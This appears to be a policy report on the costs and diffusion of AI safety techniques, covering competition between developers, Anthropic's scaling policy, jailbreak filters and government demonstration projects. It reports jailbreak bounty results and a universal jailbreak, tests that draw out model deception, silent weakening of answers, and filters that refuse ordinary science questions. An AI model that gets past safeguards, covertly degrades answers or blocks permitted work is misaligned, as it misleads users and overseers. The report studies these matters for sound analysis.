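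Adding more competitors can reduce the total amount of safety training, because each firm earns less and has less to gain from cutting its costs. The training provider may also invest too little, because its training benefits every firm but it captures only part of that benefit when bargaining over fees. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more training, but no single negotiation would fund it.

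Tsoy uses the model to compare several kinds of government action.

| Action | Effect on safety investment | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the firms' products | None if the market already reaches it, otherwise an increase | Firms may decline to use the AI model |
| Audit that holds the provider to a minimum | No decrease, and an increase if the minimum is high enough | A very strict minimum may drive the provider out |
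| Higher fines for accidents | Increase | Lower profits, and perhaps slower uptake of AI |
| Subsidy for safety investment | Increase, with higher profits | Public expense |

A subsidy works best when it goes to the firms if they are already investing, and to the provider if they are not. The government could recover part of a provider's subsidy by taxing the firms that benefit. Tsoy assumes that audits work perfectly, which no real regulator can count on.

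These results do not contradict the two-developer game, because Tsoy assumes that sales go to the safer firm. The model has only one provider, so no rival can overtake it, and safety training never makes its product less useful. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. The model best fits errors that customers notice and blame on the company, such as bad advice or offensive language. Customers are much less likely to notice a developer's weak defence against someone else's attempt to build a weapon.

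Will Rinehart makes a broader case for commercial rivalry in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Rinehart argues that pressure to release new models has rewarded companies for building better tools to align them, meaning to make them behave as intended. The main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through long, realistic scenarios to try to draw out deception, sabotage or other misconduct. A separate model scores the result, giving engineers a number to improve. Models' misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while their capabilities rose, and Google and OpenAI made progress as well as Anthropic.

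The scores show that safety can improve during fierce competition, but not that competition caused the improvement. Developers also had other reasons to work on alignment, including pressure from their own staff. Rinehart names xAI as an exception to the trend and cautions that it may not hold for much more capable models.

Companies compete for employees too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the result he hopes for a "Race to the Top". This is one executive's account of the benefits of his own strategy. The account is plausible where skilled researchers are scarce and care about safety,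 and the method would help most with practices that recruits can see. Amodei concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### Anthropic's revised promises

Anthropic had already revised its own rules with competitors in mind. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, linked levels of AI capability to the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations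 if other developers do not.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains this as a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. On this account, a lone adopter's sacrifice could leave everyone less safe, whereas in the two-developer game it harms only the adopter.

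When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said the earlier versions of its policy had pushed it to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025 without waiting for others, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and some companies built similar filters for biological weapons. *Have we already lost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, judged many of the later policies substantially less strict, especially about when a company should stop.

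Stronger safeguards looked much harder for one company to adopt alone. In a report cited by Anthropic, the research organisation RAND judged that meeting its highest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. Tests had also not settled whether models had crossed some of the danger thresholds, so the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act. Meanwhile, US federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

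The new policy includes three promises that depend on competitors. They mostly concern highly capable models, roughly those that could double the speed of AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
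- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

The promise about a competitor's better safeguard is close to a rule for adopting validated techniques. But it takes effect only on "strong evidence", so a rival's safeguard that outsiders cannot examine may never trigger it. The February version also did not commit Anthropic to delay when several developers are close together and some are careless, which may be the most likely case. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (3.4, July 2026) keeps all three promises and adds that the company would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances.

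Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky defended the February change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Karnofsky pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision and had specifically mentioned the possibility that other developers would not make similar commitments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that people had relied on the earlier promises and that breaking them made future coordination between companies harder. This harm matters in the repeated version of the game, because developers that adopt a technique for as long as others do must be able to believe the others' promises, and a company that has revised a promise under pressure is less believable the next time.

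### Does caution slow only the cautious?

If careful developers adopt new safeguards and careless ones ignore them, safety research could make matters worse. The essay *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* makes this argument, where "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. It starts from four premises:

- Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
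- Higher safety standards slow a developer down.
- Reckless developers are more dangerous than cautious ones.
- Without strong policy work, cautious developers will adopt more of the safeguards that researchers produce.

The essay's author concludes from these premises that each new safeguard widens the gap between cautious and reckless developers. A safeguard that slows its adopter by 10%, for instance, leaves it a little over a month behind after a year. The reckless developer then attracts more investment and uses its better models to improve the next ones, so the gap grows even without further safeguards. The author considers this worse than a world with little safety research, in which cautious developers stay close enough to regain the lead. The author thinks the best outcome combines strong research with rules that bind everyone, and therefore wants more money to go to lobbying and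 advocacy, if necessary at the expense of research.

The author thinks the weakest premise may be that safety slows developers down. Some safeguards take little computing power, and a company may lose more time recovering from a failure than it would have spent preventing it. Business customers may prefer a safer supplier. Even the worst developers may adopt a few techniques, which could leave them safer than an average developer would have been without the research. The author doubts that these effects are strong enough, partly because investors show little sign of demanding safety.

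Whether the argument applies depends largely on the safety tax. Google's activation probes take little compute and would barely slow a company that used them. Requiring months of extra testing before each release could slow it considerably. The argument is therefore a better reason to reduce the burden of safeguards than to stop developing them, and a good reason to support common rules for those that remain burdensome.

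### Research that stays inside the company

A company that profits from being safer than its rivals has a reason to keep its methods secret. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives. A developer might want to sell itself to business customers as the only safe choice, or be the first to comply if laws tighten. It might hide a technique that it considers too expensive to use, to avoid criticism for not using it. It may also fear that competitors would use its safety techniques to make their own models more capable.

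There is better evidence that companies keep some safety research private than there is about why they do so. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, reported that most of its work on extinction-level risks was published, while Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. Researchers at Anthropic said they were generally free to publish but had to weigh the effort involved. Google DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a *Financial Times* report.

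According to the essay, ordinary causes may explain most of the silence. Writing a good paper takes time that a product team may not have, and some results would help attackers. There is clearer evidence for commercial secrecy as a cause in the self-driving car industry, where Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about why companies rarely share crash data. Interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one called the data "the new gold".

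Competition can therefore increase spending on safety, as in Tsoy's model, but slow the spread of the techniques that spending produces. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Based on public information, the agreement does not seem to cover techniques for dealing with them.

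### Calls for a joint slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the improvement of their models when safeguards could not keep up. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (AFP, 2026) notes that Anthropic had made a similar call in June, and that in July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also petitioned the US government to help pace automated AI development.

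The leaders supported different remedies. Altman agreed to Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Elon Musk of xAI wanted competitors to review one another's models before release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favoured an industry-wide standards body. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

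A joint slowdown would remove the penalty for slowing alone, but in a prisoner's dilemma each company still gains by quietly breaking the agreement. A chief executive risks little by publicly supporting a slower pace, and such support does not show that anyone has slowed. Evaluators inside the companies could see whether a developer was keeping its word, which could make a policy of "we will if you will" workable. Amodei's plan also asks democratic governments to help govern the pace and the United States to seek coordination with China, so it does not rely on goodwill alone. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since encouraged similar evaluator access across the industry.

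The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* raised other obstacles: pressure from Chinese competitors, the reaction of investors and whether antitrust enforcers would allow companies to coordinate. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. Such a law would make limits on pace mandatory for the companies it could reach, as Article 50 did with watermarks.

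Anthropic also went further alone, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This looks like the move that a lone adopter in the first table should avoid, but it is less drastic than the pause in development that Anthropic had warned about in February. The company gives up sales without necessarily stopping research, so it may lose revenue to rivals while keeping much of its technical position.

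## How the performance and cost of a safety technique are measured

In practice, a company has to estimate how much harm a technique prevents and how much it costs, although both were known in the examples so far. Each part of the safety tax needs its own test.

| What the adopter needs to know | Usual measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in harm | Share of attacks that succeed, or serious weaknesses found per thousand attempts | The same model and attacks without the technique |
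| Wrongly refused requests | Share of ordinary requests that the technique blocks | The model's refusal rate without it |
| Added computing | Extra cost of processing a sample of real traffic | Cost of serving the unprotected model |
| Delay | Time until the first word appears and until the answer is complete | The same requests with the technique off |
| Engineering time | Staff time to integrate the technique and maintain it | The team's existing workload |
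| Expertise | Specialists needed to run and repair it | Staff the company already has |
| Effect on abilities | Scores on tests of reasoning, science or coding | The same model before the technique |

Reduction in harm is the hardest to measure. Developers usually estimate it with red teams, people paid to test a system's defences by attacking it, and compare the results with and without the technique. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has used before-and-after attacks of this kind. Refusals are easier to measure. A developer can run a filter in a shadow deployment, where it classifies real requests but its decisions do not affect users.

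Headline results seldom include engineering time and expertise, though these can determine whether a small company can use a technique at all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, credits at least 12 of its 29 authors with work on infrastructure. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the time and resources needed vary so much that some developers forecast future risks to plan when to start work on safeguards.

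Maintenance adds to the cost of a safety technique. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined activation probes, which read a model's internal signals, after routine updates to the model. The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before, but their false alarm rate drifted from its target, so checking only the ranking would miss most of the failures. Resetting the alarm threshold on a set of known harmless prompts brought the average rate back to within 4% of the target. An adopter therefore has to keep such a set and recheck the threshold after each update.

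### Small percentages at scale

Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day. A filter that wrongly refuses 0.4% of them blocks 4 million. If one request in a million is an attack and the filter stops 95% of attacks, it stops 950 a day, so it blocks about 4,200 harmless requests for every attack it stops. Cutting wrongful refusals to 0.05% would reduce that to about 530.

Computing costs grow in the same way. If the company spends $1 billion a year on serving its model, a filter that needs 20% more computing adds $200 million a year, and one that needs 1% more adds $10 million. A filter that saved the company $50 million a year in expected losses would be worth buying only at the lower price.

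### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show how far this kind of cost can fall. They defend against jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained the first version from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model used these rules to write many example questions and answers, on which Anthropic trained two filters. One reads the user's request. The other scores the answer as the model writes it and stops it if the score crosses a threshold, so users can start reading before the filter has checked the whole answer.

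Anthropic first tested a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for one. No jailbreak in their 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

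The researchers then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons, with filters based on a smaller model and a longer list of harmless topics. It cut the success rate of computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing cost. When the researchers applied the same methods to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The low refusal rate therefore comes from a different system than the one that performed well against human attackers.

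The 0.38-point rise is also an imprecise estimate. It amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that it was not statistically significant. A rise of that size would still block 3.8 million more requests per billion, so an adopter with a large service needs a much larger sample to measure it.

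In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one team found a universal jailbreak towards the end. The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because an automated grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

Cunningham and colleagues later looked for weaknesses in the two-filter design and made three changes. They first replaced the separate filters with one that reads the answer together with the request. This halved the rate at which red teams found serious weaknesses but raised the cost by 50%. They then put a cheaper filter in front, which passed about a tenth of the traffic to the expensive one. The first filter can be oversensitive because a flagged conversation gets a second check instead of a refusal. Finally,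 they used an activation probe as the first filter. The probe costs almost nothing to run because it reuses calculations the model has already made.

| System | Computing cost (two filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter for request and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
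| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in computing cost is large and well supported. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the final system, compared with 23.7% for the first. In the billion-dollar example, the annual cost would drop from $237 million to about $10 million. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 1% for Claude Opus 4, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. Some of the saving came from newer models and ordinary software improvements, which cut the cost of the expensive filter by two-thirds before the team added any probe.

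Other kinds of monitoring still take a lot of computing power. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, cites OpenAI as reporting that checking all of its Astra model's tool use for signs of misalignment takes significant computing power.

In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure came from the small sample and a different test. The version without a probe refused even less, so the last change reduced computing but slightly increased refusals.

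The evidence on security is weaker still, because red teams found so few weaknesses. If the final system had been no better than the one before it, they would have found an average of 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half of the time. Even at the original system's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Anthropic made the filters use far less compute without any sign of weakening them, but the results don't show that the version using the least compute is the strongest. No one found a universal jailbreak in that version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find some in the version without a probe, with considerable effort and automated tools.

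### Broader filters on a stronger model

Costs can rise again when a developer extends a filter to cover more. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cyberattacks, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure cannot be compared with the earlier 0.05%, because a session may contain many requests and the new filters covered many more subjects.

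Some users lost much more than the average, so an average over all traffic would be a poor guide to what a hospital or a chemistry department would lose. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a journalist's question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger the switch to Opus. In outside tests described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The effect was small on a broader test of AI agents, where Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and the pass rate was 22.0% when the testers included the tasks that went to Opus.

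Anthropic had chosen broad filters because waiting for better ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This reduced one part of the safety tax, delay, by increasing another, lost usefulness. Engineers then spent several weeks rewriting the biology rules, consulting experts and retraining the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no figure for how many the filter missed. Without that figure, an adopter cannot tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate filtering and how much from a looser threshold.

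At launch, Anthropic had also planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to some requests for help with building advanced language models, without telling the user. Outside testers could not have measured how much this safeguard reduced performance, because they could not see it. After protests from researchers, Anthropic made these interventions visible within days and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

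### Effects of safety training

A filter leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas safety training alters it and may make it worse at other tasks. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures this loss as

safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ),

where J is the model's performance on reasoning tasks, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model afterwards. If performance stays the same or improves, the tax is zero.

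Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how safety training affected both safety and reasoning accuracy in open models that reason step by step before answering. They trained each model on 1,000 harmful questions, paired either with short, fixed refusals (the DirectRefusal set) or with refusals that included longer reasoning (the SafeChain set). The table shows the results for one model, s1.1-32B, with reasoning accuracy averaged over three tests of mathematics and science.

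| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After training to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Both took less than 15 minutes of training on eight chips, so almost all of the downside was lost accuracy, which a company would miss if it counted only the computing bill.

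The size of the tax also depended on the model. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's science test score by only 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered the score of another model, LIMO, by 8 points, and LIMO's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. An earlier study by SafeChain's creators had reported that the data could improve reasoning on some tests. A developer would therefore need to repeat the measurement on its own model before relying on anyone else's results.

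Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain suited the DeepSeek model because a related model had written the data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied a similar idea by rewriting safety examples to resemble the target model's own output. This raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on DirectRefusal, while keeping the safety gains. At least some of the safety tax therefore came from badly matched data and could be avoided.

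Reinforcement learning from human feedback improved both safety and usefulness, but the gain in usefulness that Dung and Mai described was relative to a raw text predictor. A company that already has a helpful assistant has less to gain from the next technique, though the alignment tax may still be close to zero. Anthropic has reported that Claude, working autonomously, found training fixes for ten categories of alignment failure that improved the relevant test scores without reducing the models' capabilities.

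### Why early figures mislead

Most of the figures for constitutional classifiers come from the company that built them, and its choice of test affected the results. The reduction from 86% to 4.4% was for attacks that the researchers selected because they worked on a model without safety training. When Sharma and colleagues instead used a sample of prompts from their human red team, safety-trained Claude gave harmful answers to about 14%, and the prototype filters cut this to 0.5%. The proportional reduction is about 95% in both cases, but the filters prevented 82 successes per hundred attempts in the first test and about 13 in the second. An adopter therefore needs to know which attacks to expect before it can judge how useful the filter would be.

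Developers can also unintentionally make a technique look better than it is. Cunningham and colleagues combined the probe's score with another filter's, and in one analysis they chose the weights that worked best on the same attacks they used to report the result. Equal weights did almost as well, so the bias was probably small. Outside assessors can guard against this by choosing their own tests.

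The adopter's circumstances may also differ from the laboratory's. The first classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, and the later probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the conventional filters did. A company whose customers are mostly scientists can expect a higher refusal rate than Anthropic measured. A company that rents a model from another developer may be unable to use the probe, because the probe needs access to the model's internal signals.

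Faults can also arise when engineers connect a working filter to a product. During the prototype's trial, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, which made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, since parts that work alone may fail in combination.

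### Lessons from pioneer plants

First-of-a-kind projects tend to cost more than their planners expect. The best-known evidence comes from a RAND study, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), conducted when the US government was considering large investments in synthetic fuels. The study used confidential data from 34 companies on 44 chemical, oil and minerals processing plants in the United States and Canada, which cost an average of $175 million in 1980 prices. Most of the plants used some new technology, though the sample included a few standard plants for comparison. The companies largely chose which plants to submit, but RAND asked them not to pick any solely because its cost or performance had differed from expectations.

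For 40 of the plants, the researchers compared successive cost estimates with the final cost, after adjusting for inflation and for deliberate changes in a plant's capacity or products. Estimates made during research and development averaged 49% of the final cost, so a plant expected to cost $100 million would typically have cost about twice that. Engineers usually assumed that these estimates would be right on average, and within 40% either way. Later estimates averaged 62%, 78%, 83% and 93% of the final cost. More than half of the plants also missed their production goals in the second six months after starting up.

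Three things explained most of the variation in cost errors: how much of the technology was new, how well the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. Companies often blamed inflation, new regulations, strikes or bad weather, but these mattered less. Plants also tended to perform worse if they used new technology or had to process solid materials. Planners could have known most of this early on. Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between a company's use of pilot plants and either the accuracy of its estimates or the plant's later performance, although missing data limited that analysis.

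The causes seem to apply beyond chemical plants. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) found that poor definition, later changes and technological novelty contributed to errors in cost estimates for every type of system it examined, including weapons and large construction projects.

The percentages themselves should not be applied to software. Most of the money for a plant is spent before it produces anything, and rebuilding it is slow. A filter uses computation on every request, but engineers can test it on real traffic before relying on it and can replace it within months. The computation needed to run constitutional classifiers fell by more than 95% from one generation to the next, while the estimated cost of the plants RAND studied rose as they neared completion.

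Integrating a safety technique is more like building a plant, because engineers estimate the work before they know everything it involves. Cunningham and colleagues' first solution to the weaknesses in the old filters made them 50% more expensive, and Fable 5's biology filter needed weeks of further work after its release. An adopter might expect the first published figure for computing to be too high and the first estimate of engineering time to be too low. The evidence for the second expectation comes mainly from other industries, because AI developers rarely publish both planned and actual integration costs.

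## What a funded demonstration does and when it spreads a technique

A potential adopter can't be sure from laboratory results how a technique would perform in its own service. A demonstration can reduce that uncertainty by running the technique in a working organisation and letting others see the results. Governments have funded demonstrations in fields as different as rice farming, aviation and nuclear power, and researchers have studied why some led to wider use and many did not.

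The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Role of Demonstrations in Federal R&D Policy* (1978), which RAND researchers wrote for the US Congress, defines a demonstration as a project that runs an innovation at or near full scale in a realistic environment. A demonstration may be intended to inform national policy, to promote the innovation's use, or both.

A demonstration meant to inform policy tests a possible policy for officials. In the late 1960s, for example, the US government began experiments with guaranteed incomes, partly to find out whether recipients would work less. Such a project can succeed by showing that a policy is a bad idea, provided it does so before the government commits to it. A demonstration meant to promote use succeeds only if other organisations adopt the innovation. The US Maritime Administration, for instance, helped shipyards try new welding and coating methods,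 then invited engineers from across the industry to see them.

Officials and adopters need different evidence from a demonstration. A government deciding whether to require a filter on AI models would want to know how much harm it prevented and what it would cost the industry. A rival developer would want to know how reliable the filter was in daily use and whether its own engineers could install it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says a demonstration can also improve how financiers and insurers view the risk. Problems arise when the parties disagree about the project's purpose. A funder may regard it as a test of an unproven idea while its manager is already promoting the idea to others.

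### From the choice of site to ordinary suppliers

A funder that wants an innovation to spread first needs a demonstration site that resembles the places where it might be adopted. The Shirley Highway project near Washington, D.C., ran ordinary buses in reserved lanes and counted the passengers. Planners in other cities with similar commuter routes could see that the results applied to them, and the idea spread. A project in Morgantown, West Virginia, used small driverless vehicles on a fixed track to connect parts of a university. Its cost rose to more than $60 million, and engineers cut the system back so far that it produced little useful data. Even a flawless campus system would probably not have persuaded city planners.

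The choice of host can also make a technique look better than it is. VoxDev's *Small-holder farmers*, a collection of research summaries, includes evidence from Kenya that the selection of farmers and interference by researchers can bias agricultural trials. The results for an AI safeguard could be inflated in the same way if the laboratory that invented it hosted the trial.

The funder and the host then agree how to share the cost, and the terms matter as well as the amount. The Atomic Energy Commission capped its own contribution in its reactor demonstration programme. Under the plans for a later reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee, companies would pay a fixed sum and the government would pay the rest. Paying a fixed sum gives the host little reason to keep costs down, which also makes the final cost a poor guide for the next adopter.

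The technology should already work by the time the host runs it at full scale. A demonstration at Freeport, Texas, used a process for removing salt from seawater that engineers had tested only in a pilot plant. They had to interrupt the demonstration plant's operation to keep improving the process, and by the end it performed much better. But potential buyers took the interruptions as a sign that the process was unreliable, and none adopted it.

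To avoid this, the Office of Technology Assessment recommends finishing development at a separate test site. An AI developer can do something similar with a shadow deployment. If other developers had judged Fable 5's biology filter as a demonstration while Anthropic was reworking it, they might have made the same mistake as the buyers at Freeport.

The main reason to spend public money on a demonstration is to publish the figures, but publication also lets the host's competitors use for free what the host paid to learn. *U.S. May Need New Agency to Bridge Gap Between Clean Energy R&D* (2017), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, accepts that this may discourage private partners from investing, but argues that it speeds up diffusion and increases competition. The funder's share of the cost can be seen as payment for the information.

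Finally, ordinary suppliers have to take over. The city of Scottsdale, Arizona, paid nearly 40% of the cost of demonstrating a mechanised refuse truck that needed a smaller crew. The truck was cost-effective, and more than 90% of the public approved of it. But city employees had designed the mechanism without involving any company that fits out refuse trucks, and afterwards nobody could find one to sell it. A few other places acquired something similar, but the truck never spread on its own. A safety technique that exists only as a research group's published code could also fail to spread, because a company that wants to use it has no supplier to call when it breaks.

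### Six features of successful projects

*Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects* (Baer, Johnson and Merrow, 1976), a RAND study of attempts to bring innovations into commercial use, compared 24 federal projects, including those in Freeport, Morgantown and Scottsdale. The accompanying case studies (Baer, Conover and colleagues, 1976) include a nuclear-powered ship and an artificial knee. Successful projects tended to share six features, which the table pairs with more detailed findings from the Office of Technology Assessment.

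| Feature of successful projects | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| The technology is already well in hand | Innovations with high technical uncertainty spread little or not at all |
| Local participants share the cost and risk | Innovations rarely spread if federal money covered more than 90% of the cost |
| The initiative comes from outside the federal government | In a separate study of schools, projects that began as a response to available money attracted little commitment |
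| A strong industry is ready to sell the innovation | Nearly all projects in well-organised sectors led to at least some wider use |
| Everyone the project needs to persuade takes part | Only one innovation spread after its project left out an active part of the sector |
| There is no tight deadline | No project with a strict deadline led to wider use |

With only 24 projects, Baer and colleagues could not separate the effects of these features. For example, a well-organised industry is more likely to propose its own projects and to have money to put into them. The strict deadlines came mostly from political needs, and politically urgent projects may have had other weaknesses.

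Baer and colleagues concluded that demonstrations are useful only in narrow circumstances. Demand from buyers did more than developers' enthusiasm to spread an innovation, and large projects with heavy federal funding were especially likely to run into trouble. On-site managers generally did their jobs well, and getting information to potential adopters was not a serious problem, so better management or more publicity would probably not have saved most of the projects that failed.

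### Obstacles that better evidence leaves in place

Baer and colleagues also found that demonstrations do little to remove institutional barriers. When the Atomic Energy Commission supported its first power reactors, electricity companies could not buy liability insurance against a nuclear accident, and even years of perfect operation would not have changed that. The early demonstrations did reveal the problem, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the damages that people could claim after an accident. Later demonstrations helped nuclear power to spread.

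Congress would need to be careful in applying this remedy to AI, because a cap on damages also reduces what a company will spend on preventing an accident.

Other obstacles also had little to do with whether an innovation worked. Regional emergency medical services had shown that they could save lives but spread slowly because neighbouring authorities had to agree on funding and control. Synthetic fuel plants faced some technical uncertainty, but their main problem was that other fuels were cheaper. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress to consider changing energy prices or subsidising the fuel before paying for a demonstration.

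Rivalry between AI developers can be such an obstacle. In the first two-developer game, neither company doubts that the technique works, so a demonstration would help only if it showed that fewer customers would leave than the companies had feared.

### What a refusal to pay reveals

Asking the host to share the costs tests whether it wants the innovation or only the funding. In the schools study, administrators and teachers were largely indifferent to projects that began because money was available, and little changed. Commitment was much stronger when a project began with a problem the school itself had identified. Money and staff time are better evidence of commitment than a spare room, which the host can easily give up.

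The size of the contribution matters too. Take the earlier example of a technique that costs $10 million to integrate and saves $30 million if it works. Leaving aside the option of waiting, a company that pays a share c of the cost will take part if

probability that the technique works × 30 > c × 10.

If the company pays the full cost, its decision to take part shows that it puts the probability above 33%. If it pays half, the threshold is 17%, and if it pays a tenth, the threshold is only about 3%, so accepting a 90% subsidy shows almost nothing about its opinion of the technique. This may help to explain why heavily funded innovations rarely spread. The funding may not have harmed them, but it may have allowed projects that no one else wanted to go ahead.

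A larger subsidy makes a company less inclined to wait for others but weakens the test. The funder should therefore pay only slightly more than the minimum that makes adopting now better than waiting ($4 million in the earlier example). Researchers at MIT similarly recommended that subsidies for energy projects be as small as possible and that their full cost be visible.

Baer and colleagues suggested asking potential participants early in planning whether they would contribute. If they refuse, the funder needs to find out why. The Office of Technology Assessment discusses technical doubts, poor economics and institutional obstacles as reasons. Participants may also be waiting for others, or the benefits may go to outsiders. These two further reasons in the table follow from the earlier examples and matter especially for safety techniques.

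| Why the company refuses to pay | What could help |
|---|---|
| It doubts that the technique works | More development, or a full-scale engineering test |
| The technique works but costs more than it saves | A cheaper version, or a change in prices, taxes or rules |
| A law, an insurer or a missing supplier stands in the way | Removing that obstacle first |
| It hopes that another company will go first | A subsidy for early adopters only |
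| Most of the benefit goes to outsiders | More public money, liability or a legal requirement |

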